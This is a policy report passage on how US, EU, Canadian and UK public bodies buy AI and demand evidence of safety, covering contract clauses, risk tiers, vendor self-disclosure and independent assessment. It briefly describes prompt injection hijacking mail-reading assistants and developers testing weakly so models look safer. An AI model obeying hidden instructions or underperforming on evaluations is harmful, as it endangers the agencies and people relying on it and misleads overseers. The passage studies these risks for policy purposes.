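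The most detailed official guide to "principal basis" is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management. Kupor advised agencies that AI is generally not a principal basis when an official reviews the underlying records and justifies the decision from them. If officials simply approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. The distinction is sensible, but nobody can apply it using a two-sentence inventory entry. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without being subject to the safeguards.

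### The European Union's high-risk list

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. A listed system is not considered high-risk if it does not materially influence the decision, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal circumstances such as their finances or health.

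Most of the duties fall on the supplier, which must manage risks, document the system and assess whether it conforms to the Act. For benefits systems, the supplier can do the conformity assessment itself. According to *Challenges in AI Public Procurement*, the public buyer must verify that the supplier has met its obligations and then use the system according to the instructions. Before deployment, the buyer must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which identifies who could be harmed and what the buyer will do if that happens. A body buying facial recognition might discover through this assessment that it needs accuracy figures for different demographic groups, and its best chance to demand them is before it signs the contract.

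These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by a separate deadline, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. A ministry that buys a benefits system in 2027 could therefore use it for some time without the evidence the Act will later require, unless it asks for that evidence in the contract.

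### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision. Because the directive covers assistance, a department cannot avoid it by arguing that the AI was only one input. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, made a similar point about the American rule when she told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis for the result.

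The department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the results. The score places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Peer review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | The system may |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system may |
| III | Hard to reverse and continuing | At least one expert | A person must |
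| IV | Irreversible and permanent | At least two experts | A person must |

The experts can come from government, a university, a non-profit organisation or a contracted company. Canada therefore comes closer than the other two to creating work for outside assessors, although a department can meet the requirement with a reviewer from another public body.

Graded levels also avoid the problem with the American approach, in which a single threshold determines whether a system faces seven duties or none. But departments score themselves, and a high enough score for safeguards cuts the risk score by 15%. Level III starts just above 50%, so a system that scores 55% could drop to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. This gives departments an incentive to overstate their safeguards as well as to add them.

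### Two uses of the same model

Suppose a benefits agency buys a language model that reads each claim, proposes a refusal where the claimant seems ineligible, and drafts the letter for a caseworker to approve.

In the United States, this use is on OMB's list of those presumed to be high-impact. If the agency applied Kupor's reasoning about hiring to benefits, it could rebut the presumption by showing that caseworkers read the file and reach their own conclusions. Whether they do depends on their workload. A caseworker who receives 60 drafts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including time to read the evidence. The agency can promise independent review when it buys the system, but it can't know whether caseworkers are doing it until the system is running. A cautious buyer would treat the purchase as high-impact and relax the safeguards later if the records justified it.

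Under the EU's rules, the system would be high-risk from December 2027. The exception for preparatory work would probably not apply, because judging a claimant's circumstances is likely to count as profiling. If the agency had bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it for this work, it could take on the supplier's legal duties, because that would change the product's intended purpose. In Canada, the directive would apply even if caseworkers checked every draft. The level would probably be II or III, depending on how hard it is for someone to recover from a wrongly refused payment.

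If the caseworker decides first and the model only writes the letter, the use would probably fall outside the strict categories in all three systems. It would still carry some risk, because a letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal can lead a claimant to appeal on the wrong ground.

The agency might also use the same model to summarise internal documents. None of the three systems sets special requirements for summarising minutes and policy papers. But if the model summarises claim files, leaving out a doctor's letter can produce a wrong refusal. Canada's directive would probably cover this use, since the summary assists the caseworker's judgement. Coverage under the American rules would again depend on whether the caseworker also reads the file, and under the European rules on whether the summary evaluates the claimant or just condenses the papers.

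Staff who use an AI tool on policy papers can quickly start using it on claim files without buying anything new, and a check at the time of purchase would miss the change. OMB partly addresses this by applying its rules to use as well as purchase, and by requiring agencies to plan to reassess a system after a significant modification, which can include a new purpose.

### Dangerous abilities in a low-stakes purchase

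Suppose an agency buys a model to draft emails, and the model is also very good at breaking into computer networks. Its emails are not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The use is not on the EU's high-risk list, and Canada's directive does not apply because the use involves no administrative decision. The agency can therefore buy the model without asking about its hacking ability.

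This kind of purchase is common. FedScoop quotes OMB's deputy director as saying that more than three-quarters of the large federal agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. Yet under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form instead of listing each use. As a result, the frontier models with the most government users can receive some of the least scrutiny.

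Many AI assistants now read incoming mail and operate other software, and an attacker can hide instructions in a message to hijack them. A model with strong hacking skills could then do more damage from inside the agency's network. Those skills matter much less when the agency is buying a chatbot that only returns text. Declining to buy a model would not remove its abilities, and criminals could still use it elsewhere, but a large order gives the government a chance to ask the developer for evidence that would protect people outside the agency.

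A trigger based on capability would cover this purchase because it would apply to any model that passed a certain level on tests of, say, cyberattack skills, whatever the buyer wanted it for. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 contains a capability threshold. The EU uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The resulting duties fall on the developer, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that legislators did not postpone them. So the EU has rules for the model behind the email assistant, but they are separate from its rules for high-risk uses.

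On its own, a capability trigger would miss most of the harms that public bodies have caused with automated systems. Neither MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-flagging system, nor Amsterdam's welfare model had dangerous general abilities. Developers could also avoid the trigger by testing half-heartedly, since weak tests make a model look safer than it is. A threshold based on computing power could miss smaller models trained on a larger model's answers, which can gain much of its skill with far less computation. A supplier that builds on someone else's model could also pass the check with one version and switch to a stronger one after winning the contract.

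Contract value is the easiest trigger to apply, because the contracting officer already knows the price, but it is also the least related to risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports a median value of about $1 million across more than 600 state AI contracts, so a $1 million threshold would exempt about half of them. Governments also acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts, where it may have no separate price. Suppliers can split an order into smaller ones or charge almost nothing for the model. In August 2025, OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, which is below any plausible threshold.

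A trigger based on use is the best of the three for decisions about individuals, and Canada's wording closes the loophole that American agencies have used most. Frontier risks also need a trigger based on capability. Using both triggers need not double the work, because a model's abilities are largely the same for every buyer. If agencies buy 200 systems that run on ten models, one public body could assess the ten models and publish the results by version. A contracting officer would then look up the model, ask what software and data the system will be able to reach, and put the remaining effort into examining how the agency intends to use it.

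## What government AI contracts now require

A requirement for assurance binds the supplier only once it is in the contract. In the United States, the president sets policy by executive order, OMB turns the order into instructions for agencies, agencies draft clauses, and contracting officers put those clauses into each tender. By late 2026, one policy about AI models had gone through all these steps. It requires large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, to be truthful and politically neutral. The resulting contract terms mostly concern that policy, documentation and the protection of government data. None appears to require an outside assessment of the model or evidence about frontier risks, though a few come close.

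### From policy to tender

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 sets the general rules for buying AI, and its companion, M-25-21, sorts AI uses by impact. One of the main aims of M-25-22 was to speed up adoption. When the White House (2025) announced the two memos, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

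Under M-25-22, agencies must protect their rights to government data, stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public data without permission, avoid terms that make it hard to change supplier, and favour American AI. If the planned use is high-impact, the contract must also let the agency carry out the minimum practices in M-25-21, such as testing and monitoring. This is useful because an agency without a right to test may be unable to meet its own duties later. But the agency can do the testing itself or rely on the supplier's help, so M-25-22 alone does not require an outside assessor.

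The rules on truthfulness and neutrality come from President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements the order by requiring agencies to write two "unbiased AI principles" into every new tender for an LLM. "Truth-seeking" means the model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards a dogma, and its developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgements that the user cannot see or has not asked for.

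M-26-04 applies to any LLM an agency buys, whatever the agency plans to do with it. It therefore covers the email-drafting assistant, which the use-based rules of the United States, the European Union and Canada do not cover. So the federal government already has a purchasing rule that covers frontier models in low-stakes uses, but the rule concerns the models' politics and accuracy. An agency can follow it without checking whether a model is good at breaking into networks.

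The memo exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What suppliers have to hand over

For every LLM it buys, an agency must request four things:

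- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what the developer allows customers to do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary that often covers training, known risks and scores on standard tests
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

Large developers commonly publish the first three already, and a general email inbox satisfies the fourth. Meeting the minimum therefore takes them almost no extra effort and creates little new demand for model testing.

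An agency may ask for more information if it needs it, for example because the public will use the model directly. It can request that the supplier disclose the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, the kinds of content that filters block, any training that took place abroad, and the results of the supplier's own bias tests. Vought advised agencies to avoid, where possible, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. He also accepted that a reseller, or a software firm building on someone else's model, can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

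A common bias test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side. Suppose a supplier asks a model 200 questions about one party's policies and 200 matching questions about the other's, and the model declines to answer 30 of the first set (15%) and 18 of the second (9%). The gap might reflect bias, chance, or a real difference between the policies, and M-26-04 sets no threshold for when a gap becomes a violation. The supplier also chooses the questions, so it can influence the size of the gap. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for allowing suppliers to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must add the new terms to those contracts before extending them, but only "to the extent practicable".

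The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting staff, goes well beyond the OMB minimum. Before issuing a tender, the office requesting the system rates its impact as low, moderate or high and works through questions about civil rights, privacy, cybersecurity, bias testing and human oversight. A high-impact purchase needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, a legal review and cybersecurity approval before anyone signs a contract. The tender should then set minimum accuracy levels and require each bidder to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias.

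Once the contract begins, the supplier runs the bias tests. The clause covers tests for demographic and political bias, and for accuracy in the areas where the government will use the system. The supplier has to check its compliance again every year, or at another interval the government specifies. It has to give the department a summary of the results only on request, so a busy contracting officer might never see one. The clause is unclear about who writes the tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

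The letter applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now, it excludes the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories, because the department had not yet worked out how to apply the policy to research.

### What happens when a model falls short

Vought told agencies to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which in contract law means that a breach is serious enough to justify withholding money or ending the contract. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate for default. This is much worse for the supplier than an ordinary cancellation because it can count against them in later bids.

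At the Department of Energy, if the government decides that the supplier has materially failed to comply, it sends a written notice. The supplier then has a set period to submit and carry out a plan to fix the problem at its own expense. If it fails, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in its evaluation of the supplier's past performance, or move to terminate the contract. Having options other than termination matters when staff already depend on the system.

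The Pentagon's version dates from 20 October 2026. It consists of three templates, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relies on reporting by DefenseScoop. One helps the office that needs the system choose which documents to request, and the other two supply wording for the tender and the contract. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that a supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the principles. A lasting correction could take longer, especially if the supplier has to ask another company to retrain its model.

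Pentagon buyers may adapt the templates to the complexity and risk of each purchase. This seems sensible for a department that buys both office chatbots and military software. However, Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors. Small firms find it hard to price a duty that officials may interpret differently.

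Making compliance material also gives self-attestation more force. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If the government has called a requirement material, courts treat that as relevant but not decisive. A supplier that invented its test results would be taking a serious risk, but the threat of a lawsuit does much less to improve weak evidence. A supplier that ran easy tests and reported them honestly would probably be safe, because "truth-seeking" and "neutral" are too vague for anyone to prove that it knew its model fell short.

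### How GSA's clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs many of the contracts through which other federal agencies buy technology, so its contract terms apply well beyond a single department. GSA published the first draft of its new AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026 under the title *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and initially gave companies two weeks to comment. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that GSA then extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause. GSA issued a revised draft on 17 June and the final clause on 28 September.

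| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with some exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Foreign AI | Ban on components made or controlled by non-US entities | Preference for American LLMs | Preference for American LLMs, plus disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
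| Truth and neutrality | Compliance with the "unbiased AI principles" | Detailed duties to be truthful and nonpartisan | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Other firms in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for its AI providers | Separate clauses for four types of firm | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Government's right to suspend use | For noncompliance | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
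| Supplier's liability for decommissioning | "Reasonable" costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Much of the March draft was about control over the product. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the draft would have overridden suppliers' commercial terms and stopped them from refusing to produce an output on the basis of their own discretionary policies. The second provision could have weakened safety, because a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks is often applying its own policy, which may go further than any law requires. The draft would also have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon planned similar contract language at the time, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*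 (2026), and its dispute with Anthropic arose over limits on use.

By June, GSA had narrowed the licence and dropped the ban on foreign components, which few suppliers could have met because so much AI software uses open-source code from around the world. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also notes new protections for trade secrets and a chance for suppliers to fix a breach before termination. But the June draft created a new difficulty. Its duties had to pass down the supply chain to model developers and others who might have no contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. A company that released a model's weights for anyone to download might not know that a federal contractor was using it. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association,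 called these duties unworkable for such developers in its comments (PSC, 2026).

The final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes an Nvidia executive who had argued over the summer that obligations should follow the data and not "the model's authorship". This approach is sensible for duties about data but less suitable for duties about the model's behaviour, because a developer that never sees government data may still be the only company able to test the model thoroughly or correct a dangerous fault.

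The neutrality duties shrank the most. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". GSA gave a broader explanation, saying it wanted to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify suppliers' obligations and make the clause more workable commercially. It could not drop the subject altogether because the executive order still applies. Suppliers must still provide documents and test methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the clause no longer lists those principles.

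GSA relaxed what suppliers had to promise but strengthened the government's power to stop using a model. An agency can now suspend use at any time, without having to show that the supplier broke a vague rule. If an agency terminates a $2 million order for cause, the cap on decommissioning costs limits the supplier's liability for shutting the system down to $500,000. A small firm can plan for that amount, whereas having to pay "reasonable" costs on a large system could have ruined it.

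GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which changes the agency's purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new GSA tenders on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is due to follow.

### Keeping track of a changing model

AI suppliers can change their products every few weeks, and the GSA clause deals with this mainly by requiring them to notify agencies. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a company that sells an agency an assistant built on another firm's model must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the model's developer decides to retire the current version, the company must tell the agency within five business days of learning of the decision and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. FedScoop describes a separate duty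 to report a material change within seven calendar days if it materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse.

The seven-day duty is probably the part of the clause most relevant to safety. If a developer loosens a model's refusals and makes it easier to plan cyberattacks with the model, a government customer should hear about the change. But the software company may not know about the change unless the developer discloses it or the company tests each update itself, so Legal 500 advises contractors to write similar duties into their own agreements with model providers. The company also has some room to decide which changes count as material.

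The detailed accounts of the clause by Legal 500, MeriTalk and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) list deadlines for notices but mention no duty to repeat tests after a change. A notice does not show that the updated system is safe, so the agency has to decide for itself whether its earlier evidence still applies. Thirty days is enough to rerun an automated test suite, but perhaps not to commission an outside audit, wait for the results and find a replacement system if they are bad.

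The clause also gives agencies some tools for monitoring a system in use. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers must offer commercially reasonable means for people to oversee the system, intervene and trace what happened. If a system retrieves documents or takes a series of actions, it must make a summary of its recorded steps available. In a benefits agency, this summary could show whether an assistant opened a claimant's medical letter, but not why the model gave the letter little weight. The clause does not require suppliers to explain a model's internal reasoning.

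The government also reserves the right to run its own automated tests of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use it as a pretext for rejecting a supplier. The wording is also broad enough to let an agency test for hacking ability as part of safety. But an agency needs suitable tests and staff to use this right.

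In March 2026, the Pentagon and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies asked companies for software that could run the same government-defined tests on any supplier's model, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026). They wanted the tests to include deliberate attacks, resist gaming and work on classified tasks. With a purchase like this, the government supports the assurance industry directly, by paying firms to build tests instead of waiting for AI suppliers to hire them. This may also suit the Pentagon's timetable better than separate audits. Inside Government Contracts reports that the department wanted access to new model versions within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to audit each one.

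### Europe's model clauses and Britain's questionnaire

European public buyers can use model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses were developed from standard terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems that still deserve some care. Both are voluntary, and neither is an official Commission document.

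The full version turns the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems into promises to the buyer. The supplier agrees to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documents and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also agrees to help the buyer explain individual decisions and to cooperate with audits by the buyer or someone acting for it. A city could therefore send in an independent auditor, but would have to decide to do so and find one. The clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so their force depends on what the buyer writes there.

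The European clauses are especially useful until the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, because buyers can use them to demand much the same evidence by contract. They cover in much more detail than the American terms whether a system is fit for uses that affect people's rights. The American terms are stronger on what happens after a model changes, and they set deadlines in days.

Britain's approach is closer to Cyber Essentials. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology began consulting on AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire that draws on ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), American risk guidance and the EU's AI Act. Its questions cover whether an organisation keeps a record of its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects, manages data and bias, and has a way for people to report problems. The department designed it mainly for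 small and medium-sized firms and said it was considering building it into government procurement. The consultation closed in January 2025, and no British purchasing rule appears to require the questionnaire yet.

Even if ministers adopted it, the questionnaire would provide weaker evidence than Cyber Essentials, because nobody would have to check the answers. Like Cyber Essentials, it covers the organisation and not its products, so a buyer would need separate evidence that the system it is buying works. It could still help a small supplier that has never written down who is responsible for its AI systems, and it would be cheap enough for such firms to keep bidding for public contracts.

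### Outside assessors and frontier risks

| Instrument | Systems covered | Evidence | Who checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Most AI that federal agencies buy, with extra terms for high-impact uses | Information needed for testing, monitoring and data protection | The agency | Set by each contract |
| M-26-04 | Every LLM that agencies buy, with some exemptions | Use policy, model or system card, user guidance, feedback channel; more if requested | The agency, mainly from the supplier's documents | Correction, then termination for default |
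| Department of Energy clause | Purchases in which AI is a predominant function, except laboratory management contracts | Bias and accuracy tests, repeated yearly; known risks and limits | The supplier, with results to the department on request | Period to fix the fault, then withheld payment, suspension or termination |
| GSA clause | LLM products that directly handle government data | Documents on request; notices of changes and incidents | The supplier; the government may run tests | Suspension at any time; termination |
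| Pentagon templates | LLM purchases, adapted to their risk | Documents similar to those under M-26-04 | Pentagon buyers | Response within 15 business days, then contract remedies |
| EU model clauses | High-risk AI, with a light version for other systems | Risk management, data, logs, accuracy and oversight records | The supplier; the buyer may audit or appoint an auditor | Mostly left to the main contract |
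| AI Management Essentials | Organisations that develop or use AI | Answers to a questionnaire | The organisation itself | None |

The Department of Energy's guidance to its staff mentions "independent testing" but doesn't specify who should be independent of whom, and the clause that suppliers sign leaves the testing to them. Under the GSA clause, a contractor can use existing audit reports and certificates to show that it has vetted its subcontractors, which makes a certificate somewhat more valuable to a firm that already has one. But a subcontractor's own attestation can also serve as evidence, so a firm without a certificate has little reason to pay for an assessment.

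Outside assessors do have an established role in cloud security. The GSA clause generally requires government data to stay on agreed premises or in services authorised under FedRAMP, a scheme that has long relied on accredited independent assessors. Suppliers can also reuse security reports they already file under FedRAMP, if the reports contain substantially the same information and also go to the contracting officer. The assessors check whether an intruder could break into the cloud service, but not whether the model running on it would help someone attack another target, such as a power company.

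Agencies can receive evidence about frontier risks almost incidentally. Developers of frontier models often include the results of cyberattack and biological weapons tests in their system cards, and M-26-04 requires agencies to request a card of some kind. The Department of Energy can also ask what the supplier did to try to provoke harmful behaviour before release. But officials do not have to consider frontier risks when reading these results, nor do they have to reject a model because of them. Vought told agencies to request extra information only on matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, so using M-26-04 to demand test results on weapons would go beyond its purpose.

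In a footnote, however, Vought allows agencies to use suppliers' disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, provided the tender lists the relevant criteria. An agency buying an email assistant that can operate other software could therefore state in the tender that it will give points for independent tests of the model's hacking skills and its resistance to hidden instructions. It could accept a report on a named model version and ask for a new report when the supplier gives notice of a replacement. Giving points for assessments would create less demand for them than strictly requiring them, but it would need no new law or OMB memo.

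## From vendors' own reports to independent assessment

American contract terms for AI mostly rely on documents that suppliers write about their own products. A public buyer could learn a good deal from them if suppliers answered fully, but many of the documents leave out the facts a buyer would need to judge the system.

### What suppliers disclose about themselves

The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of more than 600 American public bodies, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form that asks AI suppliers 23 open-ended questions about what a system does, what data trained it, how well it performs and how the company manages its risks. Suppliers answer in blank text boxes, so they decide how much detail to give. The coalition keeps a registry of completed forms, many of them public, but it mainly checks them for completeness rather than accuracy.

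Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed FactSheets and spent more than 20 hours interviewing nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score. No performance results were reported in 21 FactSheets, most of which named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure for it.

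Some answers could have described almost any product. One supplier wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Another mentioned training on tens of thousands of images but did not say what the images showed. Many suppliers left the question about responsible AI blank, supplied a broken link or wrote that their procedures were still in progress. Others answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report. That figure matters to a buyer, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the faster reports contain.

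An accuracy figure can also mislead if the supplier does not describe the test behind it. One FactSheet reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Suppose a city chatbot gets that score on 1,000 questions, of which 800 are about opening hours and 200 about eligibility for benefits. It could have answered 98% of the questions about opening hours correctly but only 58% of those about eligibility. If half of the city's enquiries were about eligibility, the chatbot's accuracy would fall to 78%, and most of the errors would affect people asking about benefits. Results on a public dataset would have let buyers compare products, but none of the suppliers in the study reported any.

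The interviews help explain why the answers were so thin. Suppliers often saw the FactSheet as marketing, since the registry might be the first place a customer saw their product. Officials mostly wanted evidence that a system was safe and suited their needs, although one city finance specialist cared only whether it solved the problem. People on both sides also valued the form as a way to start a conversation. A privacy specialist recalled a supplier that gave candid but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to hold them against it.

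Suppliers were also reluctant to share information because they feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain anything they wrote to a government. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had trained it. More pressure from the buyer might overcome a supplier's reluctance, but the supplier still could not share information it did not have.

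The scores do not show whether a supplier withheld a test result or never ran the test. A promise of confidentiality might persuade suppliers to share results they have withheld, but someone would still have to run any missing tests. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to mandatory disclosure, because the FactSheet is voluntary. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether making disclosure mandatory would encourage or discourage openness.

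The researchers recommend that the coalition not base its quality certification on FactSheets alone, and that local governments use the form to decide what to ask next. For example, if a supplier writes that it controls bias through mandatory human review, the agency can ask who reviews the system's outputs and how often they overturn them. For evidence of quality, the researchers point to independent audits, pilots, direct testing and the experience of agencies that have already bought the product.

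### How an outside assessment works

Under the traditional route through FedRAMP, the US cloud security scheme, a cloud company that wants federal customers hires and pays an accredited assessor. The assessor reviews the company's security documents, tests the service and writes a report. A federal agency, not the assessor, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the service. Other agencies can use the same evidence. Under a 2022 law, they must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but each agency still makes its own decision about using the service.

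This arrangement divides the work sensibly. The supplier pays for the assessment, a specialist does the technical work, and a public official answers for the decision. Because agencies reuse the full assessment, they can concentrate on how they will configure the service.

Reuse gets harder when one scheme has to recognise another. Defence contractors that store certain sensitive information in the cloud must use a FedRAMP-authorised service or prove that theirs is equivalent. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits assessors for the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme, says contractors struggle to work out whether a supplier counts as a cloud provider and whether its FedRAMP status is still valid. FedRAMP's move to a newer route, 20x, has added to the confusion. The Cyber AB wants the Pentagon to accept other independent certificates where they cover the relevant controls. AI buyers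 would face similar questions if several assurance schemes developed side by side.

An AI assessor needs more information than a security questionnaire provides. The UK government's roadmap for third-party assurance lists the system's requirements, inputs, outputs, algorithm and parameters, along with records of monitoring and changes and documents on how the organisation manages the system. Access can range from reading documents to "white box" inspection of a model's inner workings.

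The access an assessor needs depends on what the buyer wants to know. An assessor could test a benefits assistant on old claims just by querying it. But if the supplier had trained the model on those claims, the score would be too high, and the assessor would need information about the training data to detect the problem. The assessor would also need the change records to confirm that caseworkers were using the version it tested.

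Suppliers often refuse such access to protect trade secrets, or because they do not know what an assessor legitimately needs. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an assessor can run tests but cannot copy the model or data. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted enclaves for AI evaluation.

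The British Standards Institution (BSI) began selling three new kinds of AI assessment in October 2026. One, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, tests a finished application, such as a chatbot, for correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity. The result reflects the customer's own data and instructions, which makes it useful to that customer, but a buyer with different data cannot simply rely on it. The second examines how a company manages the risks of a particular product and awards a certificate, which other buyers should be able to reuse more easily. The third prepares suppliers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under the EU's AI Act. BSI cannot yet issue the formal certificate under the Act because it is still seeking the necessary EU designation.

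### A defence mandate that outran its assessors

For years, the Pentagon relied on contractors to report on their own cybersecurity. Since 2016 it has required companies that handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret) to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet them. The department responded in 2020 by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It simplified the program in 2024 after small firms complained about cost and complexity.

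GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, sets out the three levels. At Level 1, companies with less sensitive contract information check themselves against 15 requirements every year. At Level 2, companies with defence-related controlled information must have an accredited assessor check them against 110 requirements every three years. At Level 3, which covers the most critical information, the Pentagon's own assessment centre checks companies against 24 further requirements.

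CMMC gives its private assessors more power than FedRAMP does, because a Level 2 assessor itself grants the certificate. The Pentagon's centre therefore tests each assessment firm's own systems against the 110 requirements before The Cyber AB accredits the firm.

The Cyber AB calls self-assessment a failed method, even with the threat of prosecution for false claims. It has a stake in this view, since it would lose its role if the Pentagon returned to self-assessment. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive because it is unflattering. Its self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice assessment and the official one that followed. It also notes that IT staff who report faults to company leaders may seem to be reporting their own failures.

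The difficulty was finding enough people to do the assessments. The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small. By August 2026 the scheme had just over 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors, who had issued about 2,000 Level 2 certificates since early 2025, or roughly 1,300 a year and 12 per firm each year. If one contractor in five needed a certificate every three years, assessors would have to issue more than 13,000 a year, ten times as many. Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the scheme needed thousands of assessors, not around 100, to cut waiting times and fees.

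GAO had found in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for dealing with a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers if serious problems arose. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the causes of those problems and that issuing too many could undermine the scheme's purpose.

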